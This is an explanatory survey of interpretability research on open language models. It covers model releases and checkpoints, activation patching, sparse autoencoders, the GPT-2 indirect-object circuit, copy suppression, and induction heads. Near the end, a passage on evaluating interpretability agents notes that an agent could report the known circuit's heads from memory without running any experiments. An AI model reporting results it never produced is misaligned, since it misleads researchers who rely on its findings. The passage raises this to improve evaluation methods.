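# Open language models as test subjects for interpretability research

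## What a model release must contain to support interpretability research

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. With language models, researchers read the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the next word, change some of them, and record the effect on the output. A company that offers its model only through a chat window or a programming interface does not share those numbers, so outside researchers work mainly on models they can download.

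An open-weight model has final parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights) that anyone can download, whether or not its training data are public. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. The difference matters because some research questions are about the finished network and others are about how training produced it.

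### How a transformer predicts the next token

GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and most other language models are decoder-only transformers. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average of $-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ over a very large body of text, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$.

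Inside the model, each token position has a vector, a list of numbers. In the Pythia suite, which the research group EleutherAI trained with one recipe at many sizes, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, give the vector 768 entries in the 160-million-parameter model and 5,120 in the 12-billion one. The vector passes through a stack of layers (12 and 36 of them, respectively), and each layer adds to it. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving out some normalization steps, a standard layer computes

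$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which are the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights only for that position and earlier ones, uses them to average vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities.

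Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the contributions of all the heads and MLPs. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one contribution and leave the rest of the network running.

### Ablation, patching, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). To ablate an attention head, a researcher replaces its output with zeros, or with its average output over many prompts, and runs the model again. If the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" falls from 3 to 0.5, the head contributes substantially to the answer. However, the drop does not show what information the head carried, and a small drop does not prove that the head was inactive, since later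 heads sometimes compensate for the loss.

Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on the prompt above and on a second one in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". Then she saves one head's output from the first run and inserts it at the same place in the second. Writing $\Delta$ for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", a common score for the result is

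$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 3 on the first prompt, −3 on the second and 0 after patching, the score is 0.5, which means that one head's output shifts the model halfway from one answer to the other.

A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a given task. Suppose a text contains the invented place name "Quill Harbour" and later the word "Quill" again, and each word is one token. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Harbour" carries information about "Quill". At the second "Quill", a head in a later layer attends strongly to positions that carry this information and raises the logit of the token there, "Harbour". The later head is an induction head, and the two heads form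 a circuit. To test such a claim, researchers ablate the components outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains.

Heads are convenient units because the architecture defines them. The residual stream has no such ready-made parts: a single entry of the vector seldom corresponds to one recognizable property of the text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

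$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0.$$

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes SAEs trained on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose vector has 4,096 entries. Each SAE has about 64,000 directions, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at any token. Each direction is a candidate feature, meaning it may represent a recognizable property. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the SAE's directions by how strongly they were active, found one associated with Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it by subtracting a multiple of $d_i$ from the residual stream. This removed the Chinese and left the English answer. The example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

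An SAE also loses some of the information in the activations it reconstructs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, at layer 6 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with about 38 active directions per token left about 23% of the variance unexplained, and one with 76 left about 19%. A researcher who studies only the SAE cannot see what the model does with the remainder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and reconstructs the MLP's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 directions each to trace circuits through the MLPs in Qwen3.

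### What each level of openness allows

Developers differ in how much they release with their models. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the OLMo models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists several examples. Mixtral's developer released the weights and a brief report. MPT's developer described the make-up of its training data but did not release the data, while Falcon's developer released part of its data. The developers of Pythia and BLOOM released code, checkpoints and data.

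A researcher who can only query a model through an interface can measure how often it answers "Mary" and how that rate changes with the names or the wording, but she cannot find out which attention heads produce the answer, because ablation and patching require access to the model's intermediate vectors.

With open weights, researchers can run all of the methods above and train a new SAE. But they cannot tell from the final weights when in training an attention head took on its role, or what it did before. For reasons like this, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) argue in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that open weights, as the end product of a long pipeline, cannot by themselves support many kinds of research on model behaviour. A release can also leave out some weights. Alibaba has not released the base version of its Qwen3 32B model, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3*,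 so outsiders cannot compare the model before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a chat or reasoning model.

Once checkpoints are available, a researcher can repeat the same patching experiment on each one to find out when the head appeared. Closer checkpoints give a more precise answer. Pythia has a checkpoint at step 0, ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps, or every 2.1 billion tokens, to step 143,000. Ai2 offers OLMo 2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, but the 13-billion-parameter model trains on about 8.4 billion tokens over 1,000 steps. At that spacing, a change within the first few billion tokens shows up only as a difference between two neighbouring checkpoints. If the developer keeps the training data private, outside researchers cannot check whether a passage the model reproduces word for word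 came from that data.

Public data make that check possible. They also let a researcher count how often the training text mentions a fact and test whether the model does better on frequent facts than on rare ones. But the data alone don't show what the model had seen by a given checkpoint, or even by the end of training. Biderman and colleagues count 334 billion tokens in the standard version of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, but each model trained on about 300 billion, so roughly a tenth of the corpus may never have reached a model. They urge researchers to use their data loader, which reproduces the actual training batches. Ettinger and colleagues handle the same problem for Olmo 3 by releasing both the pool of cleaned source text, which has 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, and the mix of about 6 trillion tokens drawn from it for training.

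The data order, the exact sequence in which a model received its training text, shows what the model had seen by each checkpoint. Researchers can use it to test whether a model memorizes passages from late in training more readily than early ones. With a single training run, however, they cannot tell whether a result is a regularity or an accident of the seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) therefore trained nine more copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, with different starting parameters and data orders. Accuracy was mostly consistent across copies, but the copies agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions. Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement, settled near 0.5.

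A researcher with all of this can check whether a circuit appears in every run or only in some, but only in small models, because the extra seeds are available only for models with up to 410 million parameters. Another group had trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues reported in March 2025 that those checkpoints were not public.

### The main model families compared

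In 2023 Biderman and colleagues rated seven model suites by whether the weights and data were public, whether the training order was known, and whether that order was the same at every model size. They also counted the checkpoints available for every model in a suite. GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5 each had one, OPT had two, BLOOM eight, GPT-Neo 30 and Pythia 154. No suite before Pythia met all their conditions.

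The table below covers the model families that matter most for interpretability as of late 2026. It has columns for seeds and SAEs, which the 2023 comparison lacked. It includes the TinyStories models, very small transformers that Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained in 2023 on synthetic children's stories. Where an entry reads "No major suite", individual research groups may have trained smaller sets of SAEs.

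| Family | Sizes | Checkpoints | Public data | Known data order | Seeds | Released SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M to 1.5B | Final only | No | No | One | OpenAI's, for GPT-2 small |
| TinyStories models | About 1M to 33M | Final only | Yes | No | One | No major suite |
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 154 per run | Yes | Yes, batch by batch | Ten up to 410M, one above | No major suite |
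| OLMo | 1B to 32B | Hundreds to thousands | Yes | Yes for the first OLMo | One for pretraining; OLMo 2 varies the data order in mid-training | No major suite |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | 270M to 27B | Final only | No | No | One | Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B to 405B | Final only | No | No | One | Llama Scope, for the 8B model |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 1.7B to 35B in Qwen-Scope; larger models exist | Final only | No | No | One | Qwen-Scope, for seven models |

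The GPT-2 row describes OpenAI's own release. Karamcheti and colleagues retrained GPT-2 in 2021, and van der Wal and colleagues describe the result as ten runs across the 124M and 355M sizes, with 600 checkpoints each. Researchers can use these checkpoints to study how GPT-2 develops during training, but the retrained models are different from the one that most GPT-2 studies examine.

The model families that release checkpoints and training data lack large SAE suites. Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, although *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that the suite's medium-sparsity SAEs exist for only some layers. Transcoders follow the same pattern. Those that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) takes from other groups are for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Researchers who want to trace a feature back to the training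 text that produced it must usually train their own SAEs on Pythia or OLMo.

SAE releases vary in openness too. According to the comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both Gemma Scope releases and Qwen-Scope were trained on proprietary text, while Llama Scope was trained on SlimPajama, a public corpus. The Qwen Team also dropped unusually large vectors from its SAEs' training data but, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did not specify the exact cut-off. Other researchers can use these SAEs but cannot reproduce them exactly.

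Researchers who wanted a fully open model once had to accept a weak or dated one. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, an announcement of 30 November 2026, reports that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. In their own evaluation, Ettinger and colleagues report that the reasoning version of their 32-billion-parameter model scored 86.4% on the same test, compared with 88.8% for Qwen3 32B. Olmicro is meant to do for current designs what Pythia did for those of 2023. It has five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, public training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. But its architecture differs from the one described above. Four in five of its layers are recurrent, passing information forward through a running state, and only one in five has ordinary attention. A researcher looking for induction heads in Olmicro therefore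 has far fewer heads to search than in a plain transformer of the same depth, and needs other methods for the recurrent layers.

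## GPT-2 small: how a 2019 model became the default subject

GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Much of what researchers know about circuits in language models comes from studying it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call the model's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) the most studied language-model circuit.

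GPT-2 small became the default partly because researchers could download it about four years before Pythia appeared. OpenAI was worried about misuse, so it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest model. According to OpenAI's timeline, the 124M model came out in February 2019, the 355M model in May, and the 774M model in August. The 1.5-billion-parameter model came last. Older papers call the small model 117M because OpenAI initially miscounted its parameters.

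GPT-2 small's size also helped make it the default subject. At four bytes per parameter, its weights take up about half a gigabyte, which fits on any modern graphics card. It has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, so a researcher can patch each one in turn with 156 runs per prompt. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) call this size ideal for low-level study, although they had to design an easy task because GPT-2 is weak at mathematics. The model does well enough on simple language tasks to be worth explaining. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran it on 100,000 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, and it gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

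After that, each result made the next one easier to obtain. Wang's team published its code and a new patching method, which Hanna's team then used on a different task. A third group later explained two attention heads whose behaviour had puzzled Wang's team. Alexandre Variengien worked on the first two studies, and Arthur Conmy worked on the first and third.

### The indirect object identification circuit

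A model can complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "and" | The first "John" | Record at "and" that the token before it was "John" |
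| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | Record where the earlier "John" is |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | "and" | Record the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | The final "to" | The second "John" | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name-mover heads | The final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover heads | The final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
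| Backup name-mover heads | The final "to" | Varies by head | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. It generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and paired each with a control prompt containing three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so it can't distinguish a head that contributes directly to the answer from one that only influences a later head. The team developed path patching to separate the two. This method runs the model on the original prompt but substitutes the head's output from the control prompt along chosen routes only, such as the route to the logits that bypasses all later attention heads. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" changes sharply, the head affects the answer through that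 route.

Patching the direct route to the logits identified five heads. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference. These three heads, the name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, the team calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these heads normally push the output away from the right answer.

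An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, then averages value vectors from the positions that match best. To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues patched the routes from other heads into the name movers' queries. Four heads mattered: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". These S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first mention, and the position has the larger effect.

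The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John" themselves, so they must get its position elsewhere. The team patched the routes into their values and found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. The induction heads in turn take input from two previous-token heads. An induction head normally helps to predict the token that followed the current one last time, but here the S-inhibition heads use its output to locate the first "John". Altering only the position information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8%.

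Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Eight backup heads now contributed to the answer. Four of them had already resembled name movers before the ablation, while the rest had done various other things. The team guesses that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

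### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A plausible explanation involving 26 heads could still be wrong, so Wang's team set three tests. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference for the full model $M$, and let $F(C)$ be the same quantity for the circuit $C$ alone, with every head outside $C$ replaced by its average output on the control prompts. The team used this average instead of zero because later components may depend on a head's usual output.

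Faithfulness requires the circuit's logit difference, $F(C)$, to be close to the full model's, $F(M)$. The full model's logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit comes within 0.46 of that, recovering 87% of it. The test leaves the MLPs in place, so the circuit describes how attention heads divide the work and leaves out whatever the MLPs contribute. GPT-2 cannot do the task when the team ablates every MLP after the first layer.

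A circuit can be faithful and still miss half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms running in parallel and the researcher finds only one. That one reproduces the behaviour perfectly. But if she removes it from both the circuit and the model, the circuit can do nothing, while the model still works. Completeness therefore requires

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ removed". There are far too many sets to try them all. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit fails the hardest version of this test.

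A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. With those other heads removed, each head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, but did much worse when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

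The explanation did yield a prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. The team inserted a short sentence about Mary before the final clause, and GPT-2 preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The team concedes that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

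### Greater-than and copy suppression

The IOI study left the MLPs largely unexplained. Hanna and colleagues chose a task that depends mainly on MLPs. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The total probability GPT-2 gave to later years exceeded the total for all other years by an average of 81.7 percentage points.

For the control prompts, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. Path patching back from the logits identified a circuit made up of the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9. The heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence. The MLPs in layers 9, 10 and 11 then raise the logits of later years, while the MLP in layer 8 acts mostly through the other three. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model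 received 01, the model kept 89.5% of its original performance. With the inputs swapped, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model favoured years that were too early. In the layer-10 MLP, the summed outputs of the ten most important neurons roughly make the comparison, though no single neuron does.

The same circuit handles some related prompts. It recovers 98.8% of performance on prompts that give the year something started and call for the year it ended, and 88.9% on prompts about a price range. But when a prompt gives the year a war *ended* and calls for the year it started, GPT-2 wrongly predicts a later year, using the same heads and MLPs. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and a general grasp of numbers, and this error is good evidence against a general grasp.

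Both circuits explain behaviour on a narrow set of prompts. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) instead examines what head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, does across ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In the IOI task, the name movers copy "Mary" from the context, so head 10.7 lowers the logit for "Mary" even though it is the correct answer.

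To measure how much of the head this explains, the team deleted everything it does except copy suppression. It kept the head's response only to earlier tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and only the part of the output that lowered those tokens' logits. It then compared the model's predictions before and after with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

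$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{whole head ablated}}}.$$

The result was 76.9%. The text came from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, because the original is unavailable. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation that surprised the IOI team. If a researcher ablates the name movers, the model no longer strongly predicts "Mary", so the negative heads have less to suppress and the logit difference partly recovers. The two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation in later heads. There is also evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole reason GPT-2 compensates for missing parts.

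### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87% figure for the IOI circuit depends on several choices that Wang's team could reasonably have made differently. Miller and colleagues varied them one at a time. Wang's team had described its circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the individual connections outside the circuit, and kept to the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model's does. Scores fell when they ignored token positions. Scores also fell when they replaced a head's output with its value on one control prompt instead of an average, though for individual connections that difference was not statistically significant.

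The circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang's team averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took a percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher score, partly because the percentage becomes enormous when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit "recovers" 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, but the percentages also varied widely among more typical prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

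Some of this variation comes from tests measuring different things rather than from measurement error. Replacing outputs with their averages over control prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the test measures only whether the circuit selects the correct name. Replacing outputs with zeros removes that information, so the test also measures whether the circuit can predict that the next word is a name. Neither test is the correct one, but a faithfulness score has no clear meaning unless the researcher reports which test produced it. The main roles in the IOI circuit are better supported than the overall percentage because attention patterns and copying tests independently confirm them, but the exact list of 26 heads is less certain.

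### Retraining GPT-2 from other seeds

All of these findings concern one trained network. To check them in others, researchers use the GPT-2 models that Karamcheti and colleagues retrained at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). *Mistral* (Stanford CRFM, 2021) describes five models with 124M parameters and five with 355M, each with its own seed. (The project has no connection with the French company Mistral AI.) The team trained each model on OpenWebText for 400,000 steps and saved 610 checkpoints per model, although Stanford CRFM's code page gives the number as 600. The full set came to 22 terabytes, so the team at first put only a small part online. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* now directs researchers to the Hugging Face Hub, a public model-sharing site.

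The replicas differ from GPT-2 in more than their random seeds. They were trained on different text, and early runs crashed because attention values grew too large for 16-bit arithmetic. The team fixed this by computing that step at higher precision and scaling it by layer. Any of these changes could explain a difference between a replica and OpenAI's model. Comparisons among the replicas are less affected by this problem. Van der Wal and colleagues later made similar comparisons possible for Pythia.

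Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used the replicas to ask how many individual MLP neurons recur. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they searched each of the other four models $m$ for the neuron $j$ whose activity correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They subtracted a baseline $\bar\rho$, the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons, and averaged the result:

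$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right).$$

Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeded 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. By this measure, 4.16% of neurons in the 124M model (about 1,500 of 36,864) and 1.23% in the 355M model were universal. The researchers suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer. However, they found only 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is close in size to the 124M model, so size alone can't explain the difference.

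Most of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined had clear interpretations. The most common type responds to one token (a word or piece of a word). For 18 of the 26 letters, they found neurons that respond to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. A few neurons near the output raise or lower the confidence of the model's overall prediction while mostly preserving the ranking of candidate words.

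The IOI circuit could still recur across seeds despite the low share, because it consists of attention heads rather than neurons. Two models can also represent the same property with different combinations of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour.

The checkpoints also let researchers study how GPT-2 changes during training. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five GPT-2 models through training. It reports that universal neurons appear early, become more numerous and mostly persist, with over 80% still universal at later checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used two of the Stanford runs to check a result from Pythia, where models early in training favor the repeated name in IOI prompts. They found a related reversal in GPT-2, where the model's internal state at the second "John"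 hurts the answer early in training and helps it later.

### What GPT-2 cannot support, and why researchers still use it

OpenAI released one checkpoint per size and no training data, so nobody can find out when its GPT-2 acquired the name movers or which text produced them. A copy of the model card hosted by Microsoft describes the training set, WebText, as 40 gigabytes of pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts. OpenAI published only a list of WebText's 1,000 most common domains. The amount of training is also uncertain. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) describes GPT-2-style models that predict test text better than OpenAI's small model but do worse after instruction tuning. Thomas suspected that OpenAI had trained its model for much longer, but had to infer the duration.

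The architecture is dated as well. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each absolute position in the text, while Llama and Qwen models encode relative position by rotating queries and keys. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits, which can create patterns that look like learned mechanisms. McDougall and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that head 10.7 was only matching similar vectors, and Gurnee and colleagues repeated one analysis on Pythia for the same reason. Researchers also cannot use a 124M model without post-training to study how a reasoning model plans or how a chat model refuses a request.

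Recent work uses GPT-2 small mainly because so much is already known about it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for sparse features that distinguish the IOI prompts GPT-2 gets right from those it gets wrong. The paper uses IOI because a single token determines whether the answer is right, the model fails often enough to study, and the findings can be compared with the published circuit. It counts 79.7% of answers as correct. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, but they count an answer as correct whenever the model ranks the right name above the wrong one, even if it ranks another word above both.

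Researchers also use the published circuit to check the findings of interpretability agents, AI systems that plan and run such experiments themselves. But the circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, asked about the IOI circuit, described the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads and listed specific heads by number, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic instead of a team mostly at Redwood Research. An agent built on such a model could report the right heads without running any experiments.

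## Tiny transformers trained to be understood

OpenAI trained GPT-2 small to predict text, and interpretability researchers have had to work with the structure it has. Even its IOI circuit covers only attention heads. Some researchers therefore train models specifically for study. They choose the number of layers, the kinds of component and the training text so that they can explain a larger share of what the model does.

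### Attention-only models and the induction circuit

At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers. Leaving out biases and normalization steps, the one-layer model reduces to a sum:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j.$$

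Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors into logits. $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention of head $h$ from position $i$ to position $j$, and $W^h_{OV}$ determines what the head moves from $j$ to $i$. The first term depends only on the current token, so it acts as a table of likely next tokens, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds a table that relates an earlier token, the current token and the next token. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head may raise the logit of "mind".

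The equation also explains some of the model's mistakes. The earlier and current tokens together determine how much a head attends to the earlier one, but the head's effect on the logits then depends only on the earlier token. A head that favours "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table of one head's effects has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database, because there is no algorithm left to discover but nobody can hold the contents in mind.

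In a two-layer model, the second layer can use what the first layer wrote, which makes the induction circuit described earlier possible. Suppose the model reads the random tokens "fork blue seven lamp fork", after which the circuit should predict "blue". A previous-token head in the first layer adds the following information:

| Position | Token | Previous-token head adds | Matches "fork"? |
|---|---|---|---|
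| 1 | fork | Nothing useful | No |
| 2 | blue | "fork" | Yes |
| 3 | seven | "blue" | No |
| 4 | lamp | "seven" | No |
| 5 | fork | "lamp" | No |

At position 5, an induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token, "fork". It compares this query with keys built from the information in the third column. Ignoring other contributions, the score for position $j$ is

$$s_j = (W_Q W_E\, t_5)^\top (W_K W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} W_E\, t_{j-1}),$$

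where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the head's queries and keys. The weights make this score high when $t_{j-1}$ and $t_5$ are the same token. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, position 2 receives $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or about 97%, of the attention. The head then raises the logit of the token at that position, "blue".

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with the account. In every induction head, one set of weights favoured matches between identical tokens and another raised the logit of the attended token.

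Even this small model was more complicated than the team first reported. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, later described a software bug that had hidden some of the connections between heads. In the corrected analysis, two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Some of GPT-2's induction heads may work another way, in which an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the token after that copy. Anthropic's small models cannot do this because they do not add position information to the residual stream.

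### A sudden change during training

A language model usually predicts the end of a passage better than the beginning, because it has more preceding text to use. Researchers call this improvement in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether induction heads cause it. The study analysed 34 transformers in four series: small attention-only models, small models with MLPs, larger models with up to 13 billion parameters, and models with a modified attention mechanism. The ordinary small models had one to six layers and trained on about 10 billion tokens, with 200 checkpoints each.

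The team measured in-context learning as the drop in average loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew abruptly during training from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed roughly constant. A drop of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The change generally occurred between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and between about 1 and 3 billion in the small models.

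Induction heads appeared in the same window. The team identified them on repeated random sequences by measuring how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Mrs Dursley" again. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, did not show the sudden improvement.

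This coincidence in time is only correlational evidence. During the same window a model might be learning to combine its layers in many ways, some of which improve in-context learning without any induction heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. In their "smeared-key" models, each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

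The model learns the number $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can do the work of both a previous-token head and an induction head. One-layer models showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This also helps to rule out the training schedule as the explanation, because models with and without smeared keys shared the same schedule but changed at different times. The schedule was a possible explanation because the learning rate was still rising during part of the small models' window.

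The strongest evidence comes from ablation. Removing induction heads from the small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Ablation also reduced it in small models with MLPs, but there the MLPs can interact with the heads, so the result does not show how much the heads contribute on their own. The team had no ablations for the larger models. Its own assessment of the evidence was:

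| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Researchers later ran ablations in somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance on synthetic sequences when their induction heads were ablated.

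The in-context learning score is about the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one, although the large model predicts better at every position. Most of the large model's advantage appears within the first ten tokens, which the score does not cover, so the score does not measure everything a model learns from its context.

Small models are also simple enough for mathematical proofs about training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a modified transformer on a minimal task can change its parameters in only 19 independent directions. In experiments, they found that three of these directions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time before the head appears grows with the square of the context length. The proof does not cover ordinary language-model training.

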